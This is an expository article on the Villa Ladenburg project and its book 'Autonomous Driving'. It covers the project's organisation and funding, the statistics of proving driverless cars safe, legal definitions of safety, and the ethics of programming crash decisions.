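# The Villa Ladenburg Project and the Book "Autonomous Driving" by Maurer, Gerdes, Lenz and Winner

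## How the project was organised and how the book is built

The Villa Ladenburg project was a study of driverless cars that ran from October 2012 to September 2014. Engineers, lawyers, philosophers and transport researchers from Germany and the United States worked out what such cars would require of technology, the law and other road users. Springer published their findings in German as *Autonomes Fahren* in 2015 and in English as *Autonomous Driving* in 2016, and both editions are free to read online. Carmakers, universities and IT companies were already showing prototypes on public roads at the time, but safety drivers supervised them, and nobody had yet shown that a car could do without one.

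The project was funded by the Daimler and Benz Foundation (Daimler und Benz Stiftung), which has its headquarters in Ladenburg, in the former home of the car pioneer Carl Benz. Daimler-Benz AG, the maker of Mercedes cars, set up the foundation in 1986 for the centenary of the automobile, to promote research on how humans, the environment and technology affect one another. In 2011 the company added 88 million euros, which raised the endowment to about 125 million and allowed the foundation to fund bigger projects. The foundation defined the Villa Ladenburg project that same year. The foreword to its annual report, *Jahresbericht 2013*, puts the project's budget at about 1.5 million euros a year. This looks like a mistake, because an article in the same report gives 1.5 million for the whole two years, as does the foundation's invitation to the project's first press conference (Daimler und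 Benz Stiftung, 2013).

Four professors formed the core team and later edited the book. Markus Maurer, the team's spokesman, is an electrical engineer who ran driver-assistance development at Audi before becoming professor of electronic vehicle systems in Braunschweig. He did the project work as approved secondary employment, as he noted in TU Braunschweig's *Jahresbericht 2014*. J. Christian Gerdes, a professor of mechanical engineering, directed Stanford University's Center for Automotive Research and co-wrote the book's chapter on how to program ethics into a car. Barbara Lenz, a geographer, headed the Institute of Transport Research at the German Aerospace Center and taught transport geography at Humboldt University in Berlin. Hermann Winner trained as a physicist and developed driver-assistance systems up to series production at the supplier Bosch before becoming professor of automotive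 engineering in Darmstadt.

The core team and three research assistants (Eva Fraedrich, Walther Wachenfeld and Thomas Winkle) spent the first year collecting more than 200 questions. Many were far outside the core team's expertise, so it recruited over twenty more experts. It turned the questions into specification sheets that listed what each author had to answer. In November 2013 the authors met in Stuttgart to agree on what they meant by autonomous driving. They presented their answers to one another in Monterey, California, in February 2014 and in the Bavarian village of Walting in March, and began writing in April. The foundation presented the German book in Berlin on 5 May 2015. The English edition followed in May 2016.

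### What the project meant by autonomous driving

The word "automobile" joins the Greek for "self" to the Latin for "mobile". Maurer points out that the first cars were in one respect less independent than the carriages they replaced. A trained horse kept to the road and went round obstacles. It would often bring home a driver who was no longer fit to drive, or at worst stop to graze at the roadside, leaving the carriage somewhere safe. Drivers lost this help when they switched to cars, and Maurer sees autonomous driving as an attempt to regain it and go well beyond it.

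Maurer moves from the horse, which had learned to stay within simple human laws, to Kant. He borrows the theologian Ernst Feil's reading of Kant's concept of autonomy as "self-determination within a superordinate (moral) law". Humans set the law when they program the car, and the car's software then chooses each manoeuvre within it. Maurer admits that experts' reactions to this definition ranged from considered approval to complete rejection. One possible objection is that Kant's autonomous person gives the moral law to himself, whereas a car gets its law from a programmer, which is closer to what Kant called heteronomy. Maurer defends the definition by writing that, in ten years of teaching, it has led engineering students to see that they will be building moral rules into a machine, whatever they decide about dilemma situations in which someone is bound to get hurt.

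The technical half of the definition comes from a working group of the German Federal Highway Research Institute (BASt), which had classified vehicles by how much of the driving they do. In its top category, full automation, the system steers, accelerates and brakes within a specified area of use, and nobody needs to watch it. Before it reaches its limits, it prompts the driver to take over, leaving enough time to do so. If the driver doesn't, the system brings the vehicle to a minimal risk condition. It is far from obvious what that condition would be for a car at motorway speed.

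Most people now use a different scale, from the engineering body SAE International, which uses some of the same names for different levels. ARCADE's *Use Cases* (2019), a set of workshop slides from a European research project, gives the SAE labels as "conditional automation" for Level 3, "high automation" for Level 4 and "full automation" for Level 5. A Level 3 car drives itself but may prompt a human to take over, and depends on the human responding. A Level 4 car needs no human fallback within its approved conditions, and a Level 5 car has no such restriction on where and when it can drive. BASt's "full" automation therefore corresponds to SAE's "high" automation, Level 4. The project set a higher threshold than *Risk Management Core* (2024), a later paper by Salem, Kirschbaum and colleagues, including Maurer, which counts everything from Level 3 upwards as an automated driving system.

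### The four use cases

A car that parks itself and a driverless taxi both fit this definition, but an argument about one may not apply to the other. In *Use-Cases des autonomen Fahrens*, Wachenfeld, Winner and colleagues (2015) therefore described four vehicles for all the authors to write about. They call the hardware and software that replace the driver the "driving robot".

The interstate pilot drives only on motorways. The driver can do something else until the exit, where the robot hands back control. If the driver is asleep, the robot stops the car on the hard shoulder or just beyond the exit. With autonomous valet parking, the driver gets out at the destination, and the empty car parks itself in an assigned space and returns on request. "Full automation using driver for extended availability" is what most people imagine a self-driving car to be: an ordinary car with a driver on board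 that can drive itself on nearly every road in the country. The exceptions are stretches not cleared for automated driving, for example because the road layout is new or many pedestrians cross there. The vehicle on demand has no driver's seat. It carries people or goods, or travels empty, and its passengers can only name a destination or ask to get out. Wachenfeld and colleagues saw the interstate pilot and valet parking as ways into the market and the other two as more distant prospects.

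All four share some generous assumptions. The robot drives about as well as a human and suffers technical failures no more often than today's cars. It obeys the traffic rules, shares the road with human drivers, and has already been approved by some authority. Wachenfeld and colleagues expressly leave open how to measure or prove the quality of its driving. That is reasonable for a common reference point, but it means that a chapter on urban land use, for example, can assume the car's hardest problem has already been solved.

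Nine characteristics, lettered A to I, distinguish the use cases. Valet parking shows how they work together. The car carries no people or cargo (A), so there is no occupant to protect. It may weigh from 500 kilograms to 8 tonnes (B), a range that includes vans. Its top speed is 30 km/h (C), and since kinetic energy rises with the square of speed, it has a sixteenth of the energy it would have at 120 km/h. It may use car parks, access roads and built-up main streets without special clearance for each (D), and must cope with every kind of road user there, including pedestrians and cyclists (E). The low speed makes driving in such mixed traffic conceivable. On the motorway, the car travels at high speed but has only motor vehicles to deal with.

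The parking robot exchanges data with the outside world to improve its route and its control of the car, and to let someone monitor it (F). The "availability concept" (G) covers what happens when the robot meets something it cannot resolve, such as a branch it would have to touch to get past. Valet parking has no backup for this, so the car stays where it is. The "extension concept" (H) specifies who drives outside the robot's area, in this case the human driver. Under the order of command (I), the user can redirect or stop the car from outside, a service provider can overrule the user, and the police or an ambulance crew can overrule both.

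For the other three vehicles, Wachenfeld and colleagues chose these values:

| Characteristic | Interstate pilot | Full automation with driver | Vehicle on demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| A. On board | People with an agreed destination | People with an agreed destination | People, goods or nothing; also strangers with different destinations |
| B. Weight | 500 kg to 8 t | 500 kg to 2 t | 500 kg to 8 t |
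| C. Top speed | 120 km/h | 240 km/h | 120 km/h |
| D. Roads | Motorways, no special clearance | Farm tracks to motorways, only with clearance | Farm tracks to motorways, no special clearance |
| E. Other road users | Motor vehicles only | All | All |
| F. Data exchange | Route, path, control, surroundings | The same, plus updates and monitoring of the robot | The same again, plus monitoring of occupants and emergency calls |
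| G. Help when stuck | Driver | Driver | Remote operator |
| H. Outside its area | Driver | Driver | None |
| I. Who can intervene | User only | User, who overrules police and service provider | Police and traffic control, then service provider, then user |

The last row means that in a vehicle on demand, a service provider or the police can override a passenger's request to get out, and the passenger then has to stay in the car. Wachenfeld and colleagues compare this to a taxi, whose driver can also refuse to stop.

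### The six parts of the book

The book opens with Maurer's introduction and the use cases, followed by thirty chapters in six parts. "Man and Machine" covers how the public has pictured driverless cars over almost a century, whether such a car can behave ethically, and how it and human drivers would communicate. "Mobility" examines what people and cities would do with the cars, and which policies and new services would accompany them. "Traffic" covers how far automation would make roads smoother and safer, and treats freight separately. In "Safety and Security", engineers discuss what a machine can reliably perceive and how anyone could justify releasing it for sale; this part also includes a chapter on data collection. "Law and Liability" examines whether German and American law permit driverless cars and who pays when one crashes. "Acceptance" covers whether individuals would use the cars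 and whether society would tolerate the risk.

The table of contents of *Autonomous Driving* ends with chapter 32, David Woisetschläger's study of how consumers see the technology and the brands behind it. The book has no joint conclusion setting out what its authors agreed on, only the conclusions of individual chapters. Section editors worked to bring neighbouring chapters closer together, and the foundation planned separate publications to put the key findings into everyday language.

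### Daimler's part in the project

The Daimler und Benz Stiftung's press release for the Berlin presentation, *Gesellschaft, Mobilität und Zukunft* (2015), goes too far in calling the book objective and its analyses independent of interest groups. Thomas Weber, who chaired the foundation's supervisory board, also sat on the management board of Daimler AG, where he was responsible for research and for the development of Mercedes cars. Under the statutes then in force, Daimler's management named three of the seven supervisory board members and its works council named a fourth, which gave them enough votes to carry an ordinary decision. Appointing the foundation's executive board took a two-thirds majority, so the Daimler members could block any candidate but could not appoint one alone. The executive board's chairman, Eckard Minx, had earlier led a research group at Daimler.

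Daimler was even more closely involved in the daily work. The statutes called for project advisory boards with equal numbers of outside scientists and Daimler experts, where possible. In his doctoral dissertation, *Requirements to Develop Safe Automated Vehicles*, Winkle (2020) thanks the seven members of the project's scientific advisory board by name. Six came from the car industry. Five of these were Daimler employees, including the head of vehicle automation, and the sixth was Matthias Wissmann, president of the German car industry association VDA. The seventh member was André Seeck of BASt.

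Maurer answers in the acknowledgments to his introduction that Daimler's staff accepted that scientific questions guided the researchers, "independent of commercial interests". Outsiders cannot check that, but what he said in public during the project counts in his favour, because no company would commission it as advertising. In December 2013, he presented ten predictions about driverless cars at the Mercedes-Benz Museum. According to one, no known method could prove at a bearable cost that such cars stay below whatever error rate society decides to accept. He also predicted that selling them would be risky for companies, and said it was an open question whether societies would allow them at all. If the sponsor's interest influenced the project, it is more likely to have affected the choice of questions. Weber said in the 2013 annual report that winning acceptance for automated driving required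 an open debate with politics, business and culture, and that the project promoted this debate. A study with that aim will spend more time on how to introduce driverless cars than on whether a city might do better with more buses.

The relationship continued after the book. In May 2016 the foundation began funding a project at TU Braunschweig on the role of ethical values in everyday driving decisions.

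### Influence and reviews

Maurer claims some political influence for the project. From December 2013 several of its members sat on the German transport ministry's round table on automated driving, and he writes that the project's findings were used in the round table's reports. TU Braunschweig lists Maurer, Lenz, Winner and the lawyer Tom Gasser as taking part in the round table or its working groups. Maurer also led the research group's cluster on function and safety, which helped to draw up more than 60 research questions. It is harder to tell how much of this involvement resulted from the project, since Gasser worked for BASt, which hosted the research group, and might well have taken part anyway. Maurer calls it "objectively false" to credit the project with the growing public interest in automated driving, because several global companies were promoting the subject at the same time.

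The reviews were mixed. In a *Computing Reviews* notice that Springer quotes on the book's page, James Van Speybroeck praised the editors' choice of contributors and strongly recommended the book. Ernst Dickmanns, who had built some of the earliest driverless road vehicles at the Bundeswehr University Munich, where Maurer later took his doctorate, was much more critical. Dickmanns (2015), in *Buchbesprechung*, granted that the German edition gives a broad overview of a field that was nearly thirty years old and still far from mature, but thought that some readers would be very disappointed, depending on their background. He also alleged that the book opens with plagiarism, saying that Maurer's doctoral supervisor had already used the horse-and-carriage example at an international conference in 1986. In the English edition, published ten months after the review, Maurer cites a source at that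 passage.

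## How a driverless car could be shown to be safe enough

The use cases assumed that a driverless car drives about as well as a human. In the book's chapter on release, Walther Wachenfeld and Hermann Winner ask how to test this assumption. Release is the decision that a vehicle has met its requirements and may go into series production. They knew of many papers on how much safer driverless cars might make the roads, but of none that had assessed whether such a car really would.

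### Why existing tests depend on the driver

Carmakers already test their cars over long distances. Mercedes drove 36 million test kilometres before releasing the 2009 E-Class, and testing a single driver-assistance system can take up to 2 million. The distances are long partly because some systems rarely intervene. In one series of test drives, the first stage of an emergency brake assistant intervened once every 50,000 to 100,000 km, and the more critical second stage never intervened.

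Even 36 million km is only a sample of what a model's buyers will encounter. Engineers accept the sample because every car has a driver. Test drivers check whether they can control the car in selected situations, and the engineers assume that any licensed driver could do the same, both in those situations and in untested ones. The engineers don't test buyers because the licensing authority has already done so.

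Wachenfeld and Winner think the difficulty for a machine would be meeting the other conditions for a licence in German law, rather than passing the driving exam. Those conditions are a minimum age, good enough eyesight and general fitness to drive. A person who meets them has already travelled hundreds of thousands of kilometres as a road user and has learned how people behave towards one another. They knew of no valid way to test a machine for any of this, so passing a test of a hundred selected situations would show only that a car can handle those situations.

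Putting a test driver in the car makes the test less realistic, since the eventual user won't be supervising, and other road users may behave differently when they see someone at the wheel. Carmakers also can't simply copy the railways or airlines, because city streets are open to everyone and nobody directs the traffic from a control room. Nuremberg's driverless underground trains run on closed tracks, where a control system keeps them apart. Airliners still carry pilots, and air traffic controllers monitor them from outside.

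### The accepted risk ratio

Wachenfeld and Winner define risk as the probability of an accident multiplied by its severity. Automation would remove some of today's risk and leave some of it untouched. It would also add new risk, for example when a component fails and there is no driver to step in. They compare the two changes in a single number, the accepted risk ratio:

V_acc = R_added / R_avoided

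If automation prevented 100 deaths a year and caused 20 new ones, the ratio of deaths caused to deaths prevented would be 0.2. The roads would be as dangerous as before if the ratio were 1. The ratio may differ by severity, since a car could prevent many serious crashes while causing more scrapes.

Wachenfeld and Winner point out that nobody had proved a ratio below 1 necessary for approval, although it seems obvious that society should insist on one. Motorcyclists accept a considerable extra risk because they enjoy riding, and other people tolerate it because most of the danger falls on the rider. Motorcycling is an imperfect comparison, because a pedestrian hit by a driverless car may never have benefited from one. Wachenfeld and Winner do not name an acceptable value. They leave it to debate among the people affected and expect the answer to differ between countries and over time, as it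 has for nuclear power.

### The approval trap

To see what proof by test driving would involve, Wachenfeld and Winner assume the strict condition, a ratio below 1, and count only fatal accidents. In 2012, the German police recorded 3,375 fatal accidents in 709 billion km of driving, or an average of one every 210 million km, which is the human performance the car has to match.

Accidents don't arrive at regular intervals, so a single test drive may be lucky or unlucky. If they happen independently of one another, the Poisson distribution gives the probability of exactly k accidents:

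P(k) = λ^k · e^(−λ) / k!

Here λ is the expected number of accidents, which is the test distance divided by the average distance between accidents. Suppose that a driverless car is twice as safe as a human-driven one and that both cover 420 million km. The expected number of fatal accidents is one for the driverless car and two for the human-driven car. But the driverless car has a 37% chance of exactly one and the human-driven car has a 14% chance of none, so the safer car can have more fatal accidents in the test.

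A convincing test has to make such luck improbable. Over 630 million km, three times the average distance between fatal accidents for human drivers, a car no better than they are would average at least three fatal accidents. Its chance of having none is at most e^(−3), or just under 5%. If the car has none, its makers can say at the usual 5% significance level that it is no worse than human drivers.

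This test is very hard to pass, however. A car exactly as good as human drivers fails it 95% of the time. For an even chance of passing, the car has to be about 4.3 times better. The makers can make the test fairer by allowing some fatal accidents, but then they need a longer distance to rule out luck. The same formula gives these values:

| Fatal accidents allowed | Test distance needed | How much better than humans for a 50% chance of passing |
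|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.63 billion km | 4.3 times |
| 1 | 1.0 billion km | 2.8 times |
| 3 | 1.6 billion km | 2.1 times |
| 5 | 2.2 billion km | 1.9 times |

Wachenfeld and Winner round the last row to 2.1 billion km for a car about twice as good as human drivers. That is 58 times the distance that Mercedes drove for the E-Class, and five people may well die in the test. For the interstate pilot, the distance rises to 6.62 billion km, because human drivers on motorways go 662 million km between fatal accidents. The safer a road is with human drivers, the farther a driverless car has to be driven to show that it is safer. They call this problem the "approval trap".

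They describe the calculation as theoretical, with freely chosen assumptions, some of which strongly affect the result. Counting only deaths makes the required test distance as long as possible, since milder accidents are far more common. Other assumptions make it too short. Any change to the system would mean driving the whole distance again, so a company that regularly updates its software would never finish. Testing both with and without passengers could double the total.

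### Ways out of the trap

Wachenfeld and Winner first propose introducing automation in small steps, by gradually raising the speed, the range of roads or the degree of automation. Engineers can then reuse functions that have already been released and test only what is new. A developer would begin with motorway traffic jams, where speeds are low and there are few kinds of road user, but a statistician would prefer to start where humans drive badly, because a high human accident rate shortens the test.

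They also want to reduce the number of situations to test. Engineers could collect critical situations from test drives and leave out the harmless ones, on the assumption that a car that copes with the critical situations will also cope with the rest. This requires a valid measure of how critical a situation is, and Wachenfeld and Winner knew of none. Other researchers systematically combine influences such as weather and road layout, or use an algorithm to vary a simulation and find the most important cases.

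The third proposal is simulation, which can run day and night on many computers at once without hurting anyone. But engineers first have to show that the simulated sensors and road users behave like real ones. The only precedent Wachenfeld and Winner knew was electronic stability control, where the rules let a manufacturer that has physically tested one version of a car test the others by simulation. Formal methods, which prove mathematically that a system cannot do certain things, have the same weakness as simulation, because a proof that a robot never collides holds only while the robot and its surroundings match the model. Wachenfeld and Winner therefore expected some real driving to remain necessary.

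None of this replaces the driving licence as a reason to infer general safety from a limited set of tests. Wachenfeld and Winner conceded that no method will make the cars completely safe. They predicted that the decision to release driverless cars would come under scrutiny when one first caused an accident, if not sooner, and wanted everyone concerned to discuss the grounds for release publicly beforehand.

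The American company Cruise later had this experience with its prototypes when California suspended its permit for driverless testing in October 2023 after a major incident. Loba, Graubohm and Maurer (2024) recall the case in *Showcasing Automated Vehicle Prototypes* and describe a more open procedure that they tried on four research vehicles. A committee read documents that had to disclose the remaining risks before it approved each of five stages, from manual driving at walking pace to a driverless public demonstration on a test track in May 2023. The researchers found that this improved communication about risk within the project. The procedure doesn't solve the statistical problem, since a few demonstrations on a closed track provide almost no evidence about accident rates.

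### Waymo's record in San Francisco

Robotaxis have since driven some of the distance needed. *Approach for a reliability proof of autonomous vehicles compared to human drivers* (Jäger, Krolo and Jäger, 2025) examines 1.24 million miles that Waymo's cars drove in San Francisco up to February 2024 with nobody at the wheel. It compares them with a study of human ride-hail drivers, who drove 5.6 million miles in the same city between 2016 and 2018, mostly on roads with speed limits of up to 35 mph.

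The human drivers had one crash every 15,414 miles, and one with a meaningful risk of injury every 85,027 miles. Jäger and colleagues doubled these distances, reasoning that usually only one of two drivers is mainly to blame. By this estimate, a human driver causes a crash with a meaningful risk of injury about every 170,000 miles. Using the same statistics as Wachenfeld and Winner, they multiplied this distance by three, so about 510,000 miles without causing such a crash would be enough at 95% confidence.

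In most of the 21 crashes involving Waymo's cars, another vehicle ran into a stationary Waymo car. Jäger and colleagues judged Waymo's car to be at fault in five. On their most cautious reading, two of these five carried a risk of injury, which gives 97.6% confidence that the cars were at least as good as the human drivers. If only one did, the confidence is 99.4%.

There is reason for caution because Jäger and colleagues assigned blame from incomplete crash reports, some of which didn't give the speed. The human figures also came from a study in which Cruise and its parent company General Motors took part, and both stood to benefit if human drivers looked bad. Counting all crashes, regardless of blame, still favours Waymo, with one crash every 59,000 miles against one every 15,400 for the human drivers. The comparison is good evidence that these cars crashed less often than ride-hail drivers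 on those streets.

The 1.24 million miles (about 2 million km) of driving are not evidence about deaths. Jäger and colleagues could not work out a test distance for fatal crashes because they had no fatal-crash figure for the human drivers. The distance driven is also only 0.3% of the 630 million km in Wachenfeld and Winner's easiest test, though the gap is now smaller because Waymo's fleet has driven much further since.

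Wachenfeld and Winner wanted proof before release, when only the manufacturer's own tests put people at risk. A working taxi service builds up the required distance while earning money, and can show fairly soon whether common crashes have become rarer. Proof about deaths comes much later, after the public has been exposed to the risk. The evidence also applies to the streets and software in use when it was collected. Jäger and colleagues pool two years of driving, and if Waymo changed its software in that time, pooling the data would break the strict rule about restarting the test. Such evidence works best with the step-by-step introduction that Wachenfeld and Winner recommended, in which a company starts in a small area and the authorities let it expand only while its record stays good.

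### What counts as a safe state

Even a car with an excellent crash record will sometimes be unable to continue driving. Maurer asks in his introduction what a safe state would be for a fully automated car on a motorway at 65 miles per hour, or faster in Germany. Stopping in the fast lane may itself cause an accident.

In *Sicherheitskonzept für autonome Fahrzeuge*, the German edition's chapter on safety concepts, Reschka argues that the BASt term "minimal risk" is misleading because the least risky option available may still be very dangerous. He calls a state safe only if its risk is below what society accepts. To apply this definition, a car would have to estimate continuously how likely each person nearby is to be hurt and how badly, then compare the result with the accepted limit. Reschka knew of no technical way to do this, and nobody had set the limit.

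His answer to Maurer's question depends on where the car stops. On the hard shoulder, clear of traffic, it is safe. In a traffic lane, it is safe only if four conditions all hold:

- Other traffic is not moving much faster than the car. Reschka leaves the maximum difference open.
- The car is not blocking emergency vehicles or their routes.
- A driver on board or a remote operator can move it away quickly.
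- A driver on board can secure it, for example with a warning triangle.

In a motorway jam, a car with a driver could meet all four. A vehicle on demand has no driver, so on a literal reading it can never be safe in a traffic lane. It has to reach the shoulder, which may mean changing lanes. To do that, it needs to perceive the traffic around it reliably, but its perception may be what has failed.

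Machine perception, the subject of Klaus Dietmayer's chapter in the book, is uncertain even when nothing is broken. The car may misjudge where an object is or what it is, or miss it altogether. Reschka considers unreliable perception one of the greatest obstacles to driverless cars, and some of Waymo's older test data are consistent with this view. Jäger and colleagues studied how often Waymo's cars, which still had test drivers then, had to leave automated mode. For one group of cars, interruptions due to software problems became much rarer after about six months, but those due to faulty perception did not.

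Reschka proposes duplicate sensors and computers of different designs, and a car that monitors its own abilities. If its view is restricted, the car can slow down and keep a longer distance before resorting to stopping. Detecting a problem early also helps, because at 50 km/h, braking 0.3 seconds sooner shortens the stopping distance by 4.2 metres.

### Getting a stopped car moving again

Most research on the minimal risk condition does not cover what happens after the car has stopped. Kröger and Brettin (2026), in *Automated vehicles*, examine this for privately owned cars. They list nearly 30 reasons for stopping, including power failures, flash ice and passengers who interfere with the controls. In the arrangement they examine, a remote operator has to assess the situation through the car's cameras and sensors, which may themselves be faulty. The operator then decides whether the car should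 stay put, rejoin the traffic or move to a better place.

Leaving a car stopped in a motorway lane is usually dangerous, so the operator has a strong reason to move it to the shoulder. But during the move, the radio link could fail or the damaged car could swerve into the next lane. Drivers who have got used to a stationary obstacle may also be confused when it moves. Once the car is on the shoulder, entering fast traffic from a standstill may be riskier than waiting for help, even if the car works again. In towns, the speed differences are smaller and the operator usually has more time.

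Kröger and Brettin worked through five of the causes with at most eight knowledgeable participants, using yes-or-no questions to follow each case to its end. In most cases the car could stop as intended, but in some it would have kept driving in breach of traffic rules or its own design limits. They have no data on how often any of this happens, and the risk levels in their diagrams are only illustrative. They show, however, that an operator may have to choose between two unacceptable options. They suggest, among other things, keeping cars off roads where they could not stop at an acceptable risk, even if they can drive there well.

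Operators get little help from the law. Under the EU rules, a fully automated car may leave its minimal risk condition only after its own checks or an operator, on board or remote, confirm that whatever caused it to enter that condition is gone. Kröger and Brettin found no rules on what to do if the cause remains. In Germany, the remote operator checks the manoeuvres the car proposes and may have to suggest another. In Switzerland, only a driver who is physically present may move a car that cannot move itself. Kröger and Brettin find it paradoxical that a technology meant to remove human error relies on a human in the most difficult situations.

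### What the law means by "safe"

Lawmakers have had to answer the question that Wachenfeld and Winner left to public debate. Nolte, Brettin and colleagues, including Maurer, compared the lawmakers' answers in *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk in Current Automated Driving* (2025). None of the rules they reviewed properly defines "safety" or "risk", so the researchers had to infer the meaning from context.

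UN Regulation No. 157 covers Level 3 cars, and EU Regulation 2022/1426 covers Level 4. Both require a car to be free of unreasonable risk, meaning risk higher than that of a competently and carefully driven manual vehicle. Both allow some risk to remain. In Britain, the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires an "acceptably safe standard", and ministers must set principles that make the cars at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. Nolte and colleagues consider this the most consistent of the laws, but when they wrote, Britain had not yet issued the detailed rules needed to apply it.

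A careful and competent driver is a higher standard than the one in Wachenfeld and Winner's calculation. Their figure of 210 million km is an average for all traffic, including drunk, tired and reckless drivers. If careful drivers had half as many fatal accidents per kilometre, every distance in the table above would double.

Germany was the first country to regulate the approval of automated vehicles for its own roads. It passed an act for Level 3 in 2017 and one for Level 4 in 2021, and an ordinance of 2022, the AFGBV, sets out how to obtain permits. Nolte and colleagues found that the ordinance contradicts itself. The conflict is easy to see if its provisions are translated into accepted risk ratios:

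| Provision of the AFGBV | Requirement | Accepted risk ratio |
|---|---|---|
| §4(1) | Operation must not endanger life and limb | 0 |
| §6(1) | Authorities must revoke the permit if they cannot rule out such danger | 0 |
| §9(2) | No significant danger beyond the usual risk of local traffic ("as good as" human drivers) | At most 1 |
| Annex 1, Part 2 | Tests must show more safety than with human-driven vehicles ("better than") | Below 1 |

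No vehicle can meet the first two requirements if officials take them literally. Under §14(3), a car must also leave the road at once if its state of minimal risk endangers traffic, although some danger always remains in that state. The ordinance refers to the wrong technical standard in places. For example, a manufacturer whose car leaves less than three seconds to a possible collision at a junction has to justify this under ISO 26262. That standard covers electrical and electronic faults, but cutting in too closely is a problem with how the car drives, which falls under ISO 21448.

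Officials may well read the strict clauses leniently. The German Road Traffic Act recognises that some harm is unavoidable, and Nolte and colleagues think this might allow developers to balance safety against mobility, but they expect that some of these questions will have to go to court. A company would therefore have to decide whether to build such a car without knowing how a judge will rule.

Nolte and colleagues recommend that regulators remove the contradictions and define "safety" and "risk". They also want regulators to consider harms other than injury, such as the public inconvenience mentioned in the British act, and to encourage developers to record their reasons whenever they trade one interest against another. The German rules are to be evaluated repeatedly until 2030, so lawmakers will have chances to revise them.

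## How the car should decide and who is liable

A driverless car as safe as a careful human driver would still sometimes crash, and its programmers would have influenced who got hurt. The book's ethics chapters discuss how programmers should use that influence, and its legal chapters cover who pays for the damage.

### Choosing what to hit

In the philosophical chapter, *Why Ethics Matters for Autonomous Cars*, Lin (2016) rejects the common reply that a car in trouble can simply brake or hand control back to the driver. On a wet road, or with a truck close behind, braking hard may be more dangerous than steering round the obstacle. Handing over control takes too long. In some simulator experiments, drivers who had been reading or napping needed up to 40 seconds to regain awareness of the situation, but a typical accident leaves only one or two seconds to react. Some crashes are physically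 unavoidable, for example when a pedestrian darts out in front of the car. The car then needs what Lin calls "crash-optimization", which means choosing the course likely to do the least harm.

Doing so means choosing what to hit. A car that puts its own occupants first should steer into the lightest thing available, such as a motorcycle. One that puts other people first should hit a heavy vehicle with a good safety record, so Volvo owners would suffer more crashes because they had bought a safe car. Lin compares this to a targeting algorithm. In an example from the engineer Noah Goodall, the car has to hit one of two motorcyclists, only one of whom wears a helmet. The rider with the helmet is more likely to survive, so a car that minimises harm would hit that rider, and some riders may stop wearing helmets as a result. Lin argues that counting injuries doesn't settle questions of justice,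 such as whether the reckless rider deserves the crash more.

Another of Lin's scenarios starts from a rule that hardly anyone would question, that a car should avoid a collision if it safely can. A driverless car is waiting at a junction while children cross in front of it. It detects a pickup truck about to hit it from behind. The impact would damage the car and might give its occupant whiplash. The road to the right is clear, so the car turns out of the way, as programmed. The truck carries on through the gap, kills two of the children and seriously injures others.

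Lin holds the car, or its occupant, responsible for these deaths. He compares the car's move to pulling away a shield that another person is holding against gunfire. Most people would forgive a human driver who did the same in a panic, but the programmer had a year or more to think. A prosecutor could call it premeditated homicide if she foresaw the case, or gross negligence if she didn't. The rule is still right for most rear-end collisions. An exception for occupied crossings would fix this case, but only if somebody thought of it beforehand. Lin offers no general formula, but he wants companies to debate and explain their reasoning in public before anyone gets hurt.

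### Costs and constraints

Gerdes and Thornton (2016), in *Implementable Ethics for Autonomous Vehicles*, show how engineers could turn such judgments into steering and braking commands. Many controllers work by optimisation. The computer predicts what would happen under each possible set of commands, gives each outcome a cost and chooses the cheapest. To keep a car on its path without jerky steering, the cost J could be:

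J = C₁ · Σ e(i)² + C₂ · Σ |δ(j+1) − δ(j)|

Here e(i) is the distance from the desired path at the i-th moment, δ is the steering angle, and the weights C₁ and C₂ reflect how much the designer cares about each. Gerdes and Thornton point out that a consequentialist reasons this way, judging actions by their results. A designer can also impose a constraint, which rules out some actions however well they score. This corresponds to deontological ethics, in which some acts are forbidden whatever good they would do.

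Their main example is an obstacle that blocks the car's lane on a two-lane road. To get past on the left, the car has to cross the line into the oncoming lane. Suppose the line is a double yellow one, which American drivers generally may not cross. The numbers here are only illustrative. Passing puts the car 3 metres off its path at four of the predicted moments, so with C₁ = 1 the first term is 4 × 3² = 36. Steering adds 4, for a total of 40. Stopping costs nothing on either count, so the designer adds a penalty of 100 for getting stuck. The car's choice then depends on how the designer has coded the line:

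| How the line is coded | Cost of stopping | Cost of passing | What the car does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard constraint | 100 | Ruled out | Stops |
| Cost of 20, oncoming lane clear | 100 | 60 | Passes |
| Cost of 20, car approaching | 100 | Ruled out by the constraint against collisions | Stops |
| Cost of 500, because the view ahead is poor | 100 | 540 | Stops |

With the hard constraint, the car would wait behind the obstacle indefinitely and become an obstacle itself, even if the penalty for getting stuck were a million. If crossing the line carries a penalty instead, the car passes whenever that penalty is below 60 and the way is clear. It could also use the shoulder if that were safe and carried a lower penalty. Thornton later tested such designs on a real vehicle on an obstructed road with a double yellow line, as described in the dissertation *Autonomous vehicle motion planning with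 ethical considerations*.

Constraints can conflict so that no action satisfies all of them. Engineers deal with this by softening the constraints. A rule that the car may not cross the line becomes a rule that it may cross by at most s metres, with a penalty of W · s. If W is very large, the car crosses only when it has no other option. Engineers can rank the rules by giving some a larger W than others. Gerdes and Thornton's ranking, in the style of Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics, puts avoiding pedestrians and cyclists first, other vehicles second and all other objects third.

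The ranking refers to collisions because sensors can roughly classify an object but can't predict how badly a collision will injure someone. Gerdes and Thornton concede that the ranking will sometimes give a worse result, for example by wrecking expensive property to spare a pedestrian a minor injury. They prefer to code traffic laws as costs because people treat them that way. Drivers roll through stop signs and cross double yellow lines to get around parked vans, and a car that never did so might hold up traffic and lose public support.

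Gerdes and Thornton leave open whether a human should be able to overrule the car. Every autonomous vehicle they knew of had an emergency button that returned control to the driver. Under Asimov's laws, a robot disobeys an order if obeying would let a human come to harm, so a car that expected a crash should perhaps refuse to hand over control. The car can see in every direction and probably sees better in the dark, but a human who has been watching is better at interpreting what is going on. Aircraft makers have built some systems that give the pilot the final say and others that give it to the computer. Gerdes and Thornton expect the answer to depend on whether society comes to see these vehicles as better cars or as robots responsible for their actions.

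### A duty of care instead of a choice among victims

Gerdes has since moved away from both the ranking and the flexible approach to traffic law. *Exceptional Driving Principles for Autonomous Vehicles* (D'Amato, Dancel et al., 2022), which he co-wrote with collaborators at Ford, argues that existing American law already defines what a car owes other people. Drivers owe a duty of care to everyone on the road, and the car may not breach its duty to one person to resolve a conflict with another. It may break a traffic rule only to avoid or lessen an imminent collision, and only if no lawful manoeuvre would work, obeying the rule would do more harm, and nobody else is put at risk.

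Case law supports the exception. American courts recognise a defence of necessity, and a Texas court held that a driver commits no offence by prudently leaving the lane to avoid a fallen branch or a cyclist who has strayed. The engineers express this duty as a minimum distance around the car, which varies with speed, road surface and the kind of road user. The car must not plan a path that brings anyone new within that distance.

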